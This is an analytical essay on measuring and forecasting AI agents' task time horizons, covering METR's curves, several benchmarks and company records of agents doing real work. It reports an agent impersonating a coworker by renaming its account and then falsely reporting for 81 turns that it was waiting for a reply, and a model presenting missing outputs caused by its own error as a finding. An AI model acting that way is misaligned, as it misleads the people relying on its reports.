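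As with GPT-5, failure seems to depend largely on the particular task. If it came from bad luck at each step, repeated attempts at the same task would often end differently. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent and METR's curve gave the right odds. Training that removes one specific weakness could therefore make a whole group of tasks possible at once.

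The formula also assumes that agents never recover from a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, using Anthropic's Claude to read and label each run. The decisive error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

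Wang and colleagues describe one agent that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where some code was. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Their sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents make a mistake, notice it and still complete the task.

Better recovery could produce a tenfold gain by itself, without any change in the raw error rate. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from e to e × (1 − r). An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them could complete 693 steps with a 50% chance of success, compared with 69 if it repaired none.

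### From 50% to 80% success

The half-life model predicts that the 50% time horizon is about 3.1 times (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8) as long as the 80% time horizon. The ratios in the table, measured from METR's results, are all higher. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are those Ord used. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5. The two rows for Opus 4.6 come from METR's March note.

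| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for noise | 7 hours 38 minutes | 76 minutes | 6.0 |

One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. According to Zhao, a later analysis by Gus Hamilton found this pattern in METR's data, and in 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted that the rate probably declines. The rest of a task might well be easier once an agent has understood the problem and set up its tools.

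But differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of its tasks and five hours on the other half. Its failure rate stays constant throughout each task. Averaged over all the tasks, its success rate is 80% at about 13 minutes and 50% at about 59 minutes, which is 4.5 times as long. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the long tasks it completes are mostly easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

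Zhao proves that when the ratio is above four, a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task can produce exactly the same METR curve. Repeated attempts can help distinguish these three possibilities. If each task had its own constant failure rate, the 50% time horizon would be four times as long as the tasks on which four attempts all succeed half the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later view. This conclusion assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments show that this kind of assumption can fail. METR's results so far can't settle whether agents become more or less likely to fail during a task. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory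 can predict reliability on long tasks.

The table also seems to show newer models becoming less consistent, but much of this could come from how METR fits its curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make its slope shallower, which lengthens the 50% time horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a pass, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and its 80% time horizon rose to more than two hours, which cut the ratio between them from ten to a little over four. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR points out that a model's 80% time horizon can therefore fall when the model improves on very hard tasks.

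Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long, but that correction looks far too large. He reasons that the horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, while hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. However, METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, hard and easy, so the curve should already reflect most of this variation in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's method allows for the variation explicitly, and for the strongest models it gives nearly the same success rates as METR's. Moss calculates that even a tenfold correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year, since it would shift the level of the horizons without changing their growth rate.

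People don't succeed 80% of the time on long tasks either. In the METR data that Ord examined, people had a 50% success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the average may mix people of different ability.

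*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures time horizon by the longest tasks on which an agent is still more reliable than a person. By this measure, the time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% measure over the same period. The comparison is sensible for someone choosing between an agent and an employee. However, it depends on where the success curves for agents and people cross, and because both curves slope gently, a small improvement in the agent can move that point a long way.

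### What 99% success would take

METR doesn't measure 99% time horizons, so any figure has to come from extending a curve. In the half-life model, the 99% time horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% one. METR's curve gives the time horizon at any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. For 99% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/99. If the 50% time horizon is four times the 80% one, β is 1 and the 99% time horizon is 99 times shorter than the 50% one. If the ratio is ten, β is about 0.6 and the 99% time horizon is more than 2,000 times shorter.

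The next table applies this to an agent with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours. The last two columns show how much its time horizons would have to grow before it could complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time, if the slope and the 3.6-month doubling time stayed the same.

| Curve | Ratio of 50% to 80% | 99% time horizon now | Tenfold gains needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 3.1 | 23 minutes | 1.8 | 22 months |
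| METR's curve | 4 | 16 minutes | 2.0 | 24 months |
| METR's curve | 6 | 4 minutes | 2.6 | 31 months |
| METR's curve | 10 | 47 seconds | 3.3 | 40 months |

An owner who needs 99% success would therefore wait about two to three years after the 50% time horizon reaches the required length. Ord put the wait at about four years, using the older doubling time of seven months. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because careless failures on very short tasks account for much of that ratio.

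Those careless failures could be a separate obstacle. METR tried a version of its curve in which an agent fails at least one task in 200, however short the task is, based on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. An agent that fails more than one trivial task in 100 has no 99% time horizon, and learning to complete longer tasks would not give it one. It would have to stop making careless mistakes or catch them before they matter.

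## Tests of tool use, computer use and long-running work

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. Agents seem to be improving about as fast at operating a computer and doing office work, though from a much lower starting point, and even faster at learning unfamiliar games. Self-driving improved several times more slowly, the slowest rate in any area METR has examined. Most other tests report the share of tasks completed, so these comparisons require converting scores into time horizons.

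### Operating a computer

OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks on a working Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet, moving files or changing a setting. People complete 72.4% of them. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, scores 83.4% on the current version, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks AI models.

In its 2025 study of other domains, METR estimated time horizons on OSWorld and on WebArena, a similar test in a web browser. In March 2025, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for software, maths and science questions, but their horizons for computer use were about 50 times shorter. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind.

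Inaccurate clicking may have been one reason. METR notes that OSWorld's creators blamed it for 75% of the failures they examined. Clicking has since improved a lot. ScreenSpot Pro tests whether a model can find and click the right item on a screen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% on it in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% in September, according to MindStudio, which sells software for building agents.

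Agents have become better at clicking, but they still struggle with longer jobs. OSWorld 2.0 tests them on 108 such jobs, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. An agent might have to submit an expenses claim, fill in a visa form, or choose a hotel suite and stop before the page that asks for personal details. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, each job has about 27 checkpoints on average, and agents get 500 steps. The strict score counts only the jobs in which an agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

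The best agent in the first results, Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. On Steel's leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 later reached 66.9% and 32.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 77.9% and 41.7%, but Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading for that run, so its scores aren't directly comparable.

The gap between the two scores implies that Muse Spark 1.3's failures must be concentrated in certain jobs. An agent with a 66.9% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, would complete about one job in 50,000, but Muse Spark 1.3 completed nearly a third. METR's agents show a similar pattern, tending to pass or fail every attempt at the same task.

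OSWorld 2.0 also gives a rough check on whether time horizons for computer use have kept growing as fast as METR found in 2025. When METR had only an overall score for a test, it assumed the average slope from its own tasks and worked out the time horizon that would produce that score. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a strict score of 31.4% in a run by Snorkel, which co-authored the test. By the same method, if every job took the median 1.6 hours, that score would mean a time horizon of about 39 minutes.

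If the time horizon for computer use in March 2025 was a fiftieth of 50 to 200 minutes, it was one to four minutes. It would then have grown between 10 and 40 times in 16 months, to 39 minutes, doubling every three to five months. This estimate is rough, because the two sets of tasks differ and the slope is an assumption, but it is close to METR's main trend. Computer use still seems to be well behind, since 39 minutes is about a twentieth of the 12 hours METR gave for Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

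Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per job on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a higher partial score.

### Office work and long-running jobs

AutomationBench tests whether an agent can complete automation jobs with several steps. MindStudio reports scores of 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The two models were released about two months apart.

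OpenAI's GDPval compares a model's work with that of human experts on a wide range of professional tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 matched or beat the experts 38.8% of the time in August 2025, and that GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time in December. A model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%, because ties count in its favour. The score doesn't show exactly when a model has caught up, because that threshold depends on how often the graders call a tie. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, out of its launch results for GPT-6 Astra.

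Newer tests of professional work leave more room for improvement. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional jobs with results that a program can check. On MBABench, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best score is 15.8%, which Astra reached in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Astra completed half as many tasks in ChatGPT, scoring 7.9%.

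Vending-Bench tests endurance more than the ability to solve hard problems. An agent runs a simulated vending business in which each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). According to Wang and colleagues, every model in the original tests had runs that went off course because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck repeating itself. A long time horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't rule out this kind of failure, since an agent might be able to solve a hard programming problem and still lose track of its orders.

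### Learning unfamiliar games

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best AI model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. With an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls, it scored 99.9%. Most of its failures on the standard setup therefore seem to come from losing its earlier reasoning rather than from being unable to work out the games.

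Agents have made similar progress on an existing game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models win more than nine in ten runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models of the time had found the game hard to beat.

### Why percentages hide tenfold gains

When an agent scores 99.9% on a test, even a much better agent can score only slightly higher. At lower scores too, the same increase in percentage points can represent very different gains.

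The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are easier to compare. A score of 80%, for example, means odds of four to one. At the average slope on METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.8, and a tenfold gain multiplies them by about 7.3. On a test whose tasks are all about the same length, an agent that scored 12% would score 50% after one tenfold gain, 88% after a second, 98% after a third and 99.7% after a fourth. The fourth gain is as large as the first but adds less than two points, so a few faulty tasks could hide it.

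The next table applies this to the tests above. The last column shows how much the odds would have risen over the same period if time horizons had doubled every 3.6 months, assuming METR's average slope.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Rise in odds | Rise at METR's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 38.8% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | 3.8 times | 2.0 times |
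| OSWorld 2.0, strict score | 18.2% (Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026) | 31.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | over 300 times | 3.2 times |

All four rose faster than METR's pace, but this probably overstates how fast agents are improving in general. Each row compares only two models, and companies choose which results to publish. The rise on OSWorld 2.0 is about 14 more jobs out of 108. The right slope may also differ between tests. METR found a much steeper slope on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, and with a slope like that the odds rise quickly even when the time horizon grows at an ordinary rate.

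High scores can also come from weak tests. Chen and colleagues cite studies of SWE-bench in which a substantial share of the apparent solutions passed because the checks were too weak or because the answers had leaked into the training data. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, graded three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge four others.

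### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can follow models for long, because early models score near zero on hard tests and later ones score near 100% on easy tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, compares the method to the one that Nguyen and Fithian borrowed from school exams. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

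score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never run on the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with both. Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information because the formula's curve is almost flat there, so a wide range of capabilities produces nearly the same score.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The trend line uses record-setting models released up to June, and extending it to early September gives 165. GPT-6 Astra, released around then, scored 166.

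When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months and grow tenfold in about 14 months. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the time horizon doubled 5.9 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the ECI rose by 23.8 points, or about four points per doubling. With that conversion, a tenfold gain would take a little over 11 months.

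Either figure agrees well with METR's trend, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI warns that the measures on which it found faster growth lean heavily on programming and maths, where a program can check the answer. The scores also change when new results come in. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had 164 points in one analysis of GPT-6 Astra's launch and 166 in October. Nor does a high ECI mean that a model can do someone's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the index's top two models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

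### How much reasoning and tools contribute

The 14-point rate applies to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Among models without this step, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to four to five points, the time horizon of these models would double every eight to ten months, and a tenfold gain would take more than two years.

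Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar break in METR's time horizons and in a set of maths tests. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But around the same time, companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so we can't tell from the break how much of the change came from the written reasoning.

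Comparing closely related models gives some indication of how much reasoning adds. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. A month later it released R1, which it made by training the same base model to reason. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI, more than models without reasoning gained in a year. The difference has persisted in newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick answers, scored 143.6 in May. At the current rate of improvement, the quick version is about 13 months behind, although the two may differ in more than how long they reason.

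One test suggests that reasoning alone isn't enough to speed up progress. In WeirdML, models write machine learning code in at most five attempts, without external tools. Epoch AI found that progress on the test didn't speed up when reasoning models arrived, and a single straight line fitted the whole period best. The models may need tools and repeated attempts to benefit fully from their reasoning, or AI companies may simply not have trained them for this kind of problem. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a real speed-up.

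If tools and repeated attempts matter this much, faster growth should show up mainly in tasks where an agent can try something, see what happened and try again. Programming and many computer games allow this much more than a negotiation or a hiring decision does.

### The fastest and slowest areas

ARC-AGI-3 shows the fastest rise of any test here, but scores on a new test often rise quickly once companies start working on it. Maths has a longer record of fast growth. In METR's 2025 study, the time horizon on practice papers for the AIME, a hard American school maths contest, doubled about every three months, which would give a tenfold gain in ten months. Maths was still ahead of software in September 2026, at least for OpenAI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for maths and 164 for software, a gap of about five months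 at the current rate. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software, with 167.

Self-driving improved most slowly. METR found that Tesla's system had a doubling time of about 20 months, so a tenfold gain would take five and a half years. METR had to measure driving differently from the other tests, but the sevenfold difference from maths is too large for the method alone to explain. The study found no sign of growth slowing, even in driving.

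In some areas a time horizon means very little. METR found that models correctly answered questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, and that a video's length hardly affected how hard the questions were. A person can skip to the relevant scene, and questions about long videos are usually as short as those about short ones. The price of a freelance programming job was also a poor guide to difficulty, since OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

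METR also expects real work to be harder than any of these tests, partly because tests are easier to train for. The tests in its study barely measured the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

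## Records of agents doing real work

Company records so far support METR's expectation that real work is harder for agents than tests are. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's timed tests, the best public models have about that success rate on tasks of up to 27 hours. But OpenAI's agents are improving quickly. Their completion rate was 23% in March.

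### Research tasks at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI give work to coding agents throughout the day, and the company analyses the records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes the method. An AI agent judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, leaving out those whose outcome is uncertain.

OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November. The table shows the report's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

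| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

At the average slope on METR's tasks, these rises amount to roughly two doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every three to four months. This is close to METR's figure of 3.6 months.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of the time horizon itself, assuming that the typical task length in each group is the geometric mean of the group's limits. That is 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer ones. Fitting a curve like METR's through both figures for each month gives a 50% time horizon of 51 minutes in March and about 2 hours 13 minutes in October. By this method the doubling time is five months, because the October curve is less steep than the March one.

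The 80% time horizon from the same curves hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. However, both figures come from extending the curves to tasks much shorter than those in the table. If the October result for the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the October time horizon would be 20 minutes, and if it had been 36%, it would be 13 minutes.

Agents do much better with human help. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes would have more than doubled the success rate. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.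 Human direction is an important part of that definition, because extending the October curve to a task of three eight-hour days gives an unassisted success rate of about 17%.

Results also differ greatly by type of work. EconoTimes reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Agents do well on programming tests, but serving code may be harder because it has to fit into a large existing system, while most test tasks are self-contained. The two kinds of work may also differ in length.

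The classifier is another source of error. A researcher might give up on the agent without comment after a poor result, or move on to the next job after a good one. If the classifier marks either outcome as uncertain, OpenAI leaves it out, which could make the success rate too high or too low.

OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. Before June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *TechRadar* that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

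Research doesn't necessarily speed up by the same factor as the use of agents. Each researcher who runs experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that it also had much more computing power. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the work hardest to automate will take up more and more of people's time. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher would still need half as much time as before.

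### How delegation could bias the trend

METR gives every agent the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve. Those changes could make growth look faster or slower than it was.

Agents would seem to improve faster than they really do if researchers learned which tasks agents are good at and delegated more of them. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% and 25% respectively, raising monitoring from 10% of the tasks to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%. Some shift of this kind did occur. OpenAI found that agents did more of every type of research work between January and August, and it singled out monitoring and technical help among the types that grew. Researchers may also have learned to write clearer instructions, which would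 help agents succeed without any improvement in the model.

Growth would look slower than it was if researchers gave agents harder work as their trust in them grew. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human corrects for part of this, but two tasks that would each take three hours can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, a researcher might have asked for a script to clean some data in March, and for an explanation of why a training run was unstable in October.

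OpenAI's figures don't show which effect was larger. Success rose in several task-length groups, so changes in the mix of tasks could explain the whole increase only if they favoured agents in all of those groups. That seems unlikely, but such changes could easily shift the estimated doubling time by a month or two. Giving October's agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March would settle much of the question.

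### The gap between tests and company records

Google has also published data on how agents perform inside the company, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. A model card is a short document on how a company built and tested a model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists this one as last updated on 13 October 2026.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that well-known projections greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons and compares these with the time horizons inside the two companies. He makes the same comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The table shows how many times longer the projected time horizons are, at an 80% success rate.

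| Projection | Compared with OpenAI's records | Compared with Google's records |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI scores of the companies' own models | 33 times | 41 times |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| From the best ECI score on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above. If Naam used the same company figures throughout, the projections in the first row must be between six and seven hours.

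Naam blames the tests, which need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong and so favour tidy problems over messy real work. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. He records three replies to his argument.

One possible explanation is that the ECI is the wrong index. Converting its scores into hours adds a source of error that METR's own tests avoid. METR's 50% time horizons are roughly four to ten times as long as its 80% time horizons, so a 50% time horizon of 27 hours suggests an 80% time horizon of about three to seven hours, or 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. A different index could therefore explain a factor of about two in the gap of 33. The choice of index matters more for the gap of 133, because an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours would be several times longer than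 METR's results support.

Naam has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable records. Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, its lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare the two companies' records with projections for their own models. A lead could explain part of the larger ratios, which use projections for the best model from any company, but the companies seem too close together for it to matter much. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Gemini 4 Argon had the same ECI score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

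The third reply is that some tasks can't be done. An agent might lack access to a file it needs, or a researcher might ask for a result that isn't possible. Such tasks limit the success rate however good the agent is. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success, so there would be no 80% time horizon to measure.

If exactly 20% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, leaving them out and refitting the curve would raise the 80% time horizon in October from 16 minutes to 44. This 2.7-fold increase would explain a useful part of the gap, but far from all of it. Impossible tasks couldn't close the gap alone, because an 80% time horizon of more than six hours would require at least 56% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks to be impossible, and agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour ones.

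Impossible tasks are a better explanation for the slow growth. If 20% of tasks in each month are treated as impossible and left out, the 80% time horizon rises from 19 minutes in March to 44 minutes in October, instead of from 13 to 16. The 50% time horizon then doubles every 3.9 months, which is almost METR's pace. The 20% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that a fixed share of impossible tasks can hide most of the improvement at high success rates.

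The remaining gap may be due more to how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and when it checked this on its own code, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the company's code, then 27 hours on METR's scale would correspond to 1.5 to 5.5 hours on OpenAI's. The estimated 50% time horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is within that range.

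Errors in the time estimates would also lower the 80% time horizon. If OpenAI groups some hard tasks with the short ones and some easy tasks with the long ones, success will seem to depend less on length than it does. The curve becomes less steep and reaches 80% at a shorter task length.

Naam is therefore right that a time horizon from a test is a poor guide to what a company can delegate. An OpenAI researcher who wants an unassisted success rate of 80% should probably hand over jobs of well under an hour. Naam's evidence that agents are improving much more slowly than the tests show is weaker, because it depends on the 80% time horizon, and the 50% time horizon in OpenAI's records doubles every three to five months.

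### Staff tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested whether agents' work is good enough to use. In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt in October, with 11 tasks and six models. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Agents had to find the background information and use the necessary tools, as an employee would.

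The graders judged each task against a list of requirements, using the same standard as for human staff. If an agent met all of them, Epoch AI could hand the task over to it. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

Models that score 65% may be less than 65% of the way to automating these jobs, because the requirements they miss may be the hardest ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an employee's version was clean and simple. The model had many examples of Epoch AI's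 graphics to follow.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong tested later along with four other models, also fell short. These trials cover too few tasks, all from one organisation, to provide a doubling time. But they are good evidence that agents can do most of a job and still leave a person with a lot of checking and repair.

The trials also leave out some of the agents' successes. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on its first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates making such charts. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once agents master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that agents can't yet do, however fast they improve.

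### How much faster people work with a newer model

Most agents still need human help, so it matters how much time they save their users. METR's first experiment on this found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. METR began a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as unreliable.

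The main problem was that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how much time they had spent on each task.

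METR tried a different design in a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. All participants used AI on the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work.

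People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Participants were randomly assigned and the task was fixed, which rules out the changes in delegation that complicate OpenAI's trend. Nobody had to give up AI to take part.

The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also comes from one task, with a result that a computer can measure in seconds. The newer model might help less with choosing an experiment or interpreting a confusing result. Even on the same task, the figure could depend on the script speed at which METR compares the models. Speeding up a slow script often gets harder after the first improvements, so a small difference in final speed can mean a large difference in working time.

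### Whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR has also examined whether AI is speeding up progress at a whole company. A small team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

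The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in nearly two. METR is less certain than this interval implies, and would not be surprised if the true figure were around 1.3 or 3.

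The estimate depends on which models the team includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares it with an earlier estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when newer internal models were included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A single jump would be a much weaker reason to expect fast progress to continue.

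Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, it says, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide to real ability. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. All of them are above one, so the evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it has doubled.

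METR's timed tests don't show the pace of progress doubling either. If each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed number of points on the index, doubling the pace would cut the 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 to about 66 days. The November tests gave about 110 days, which would be a speed-up of 1.2 times. But those tests cover public models from several companies, while the Anthropic estimate includes unreleased ones.

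METR tentatively attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, it would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But ruling out compute doesn't establish that AI is the cause. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

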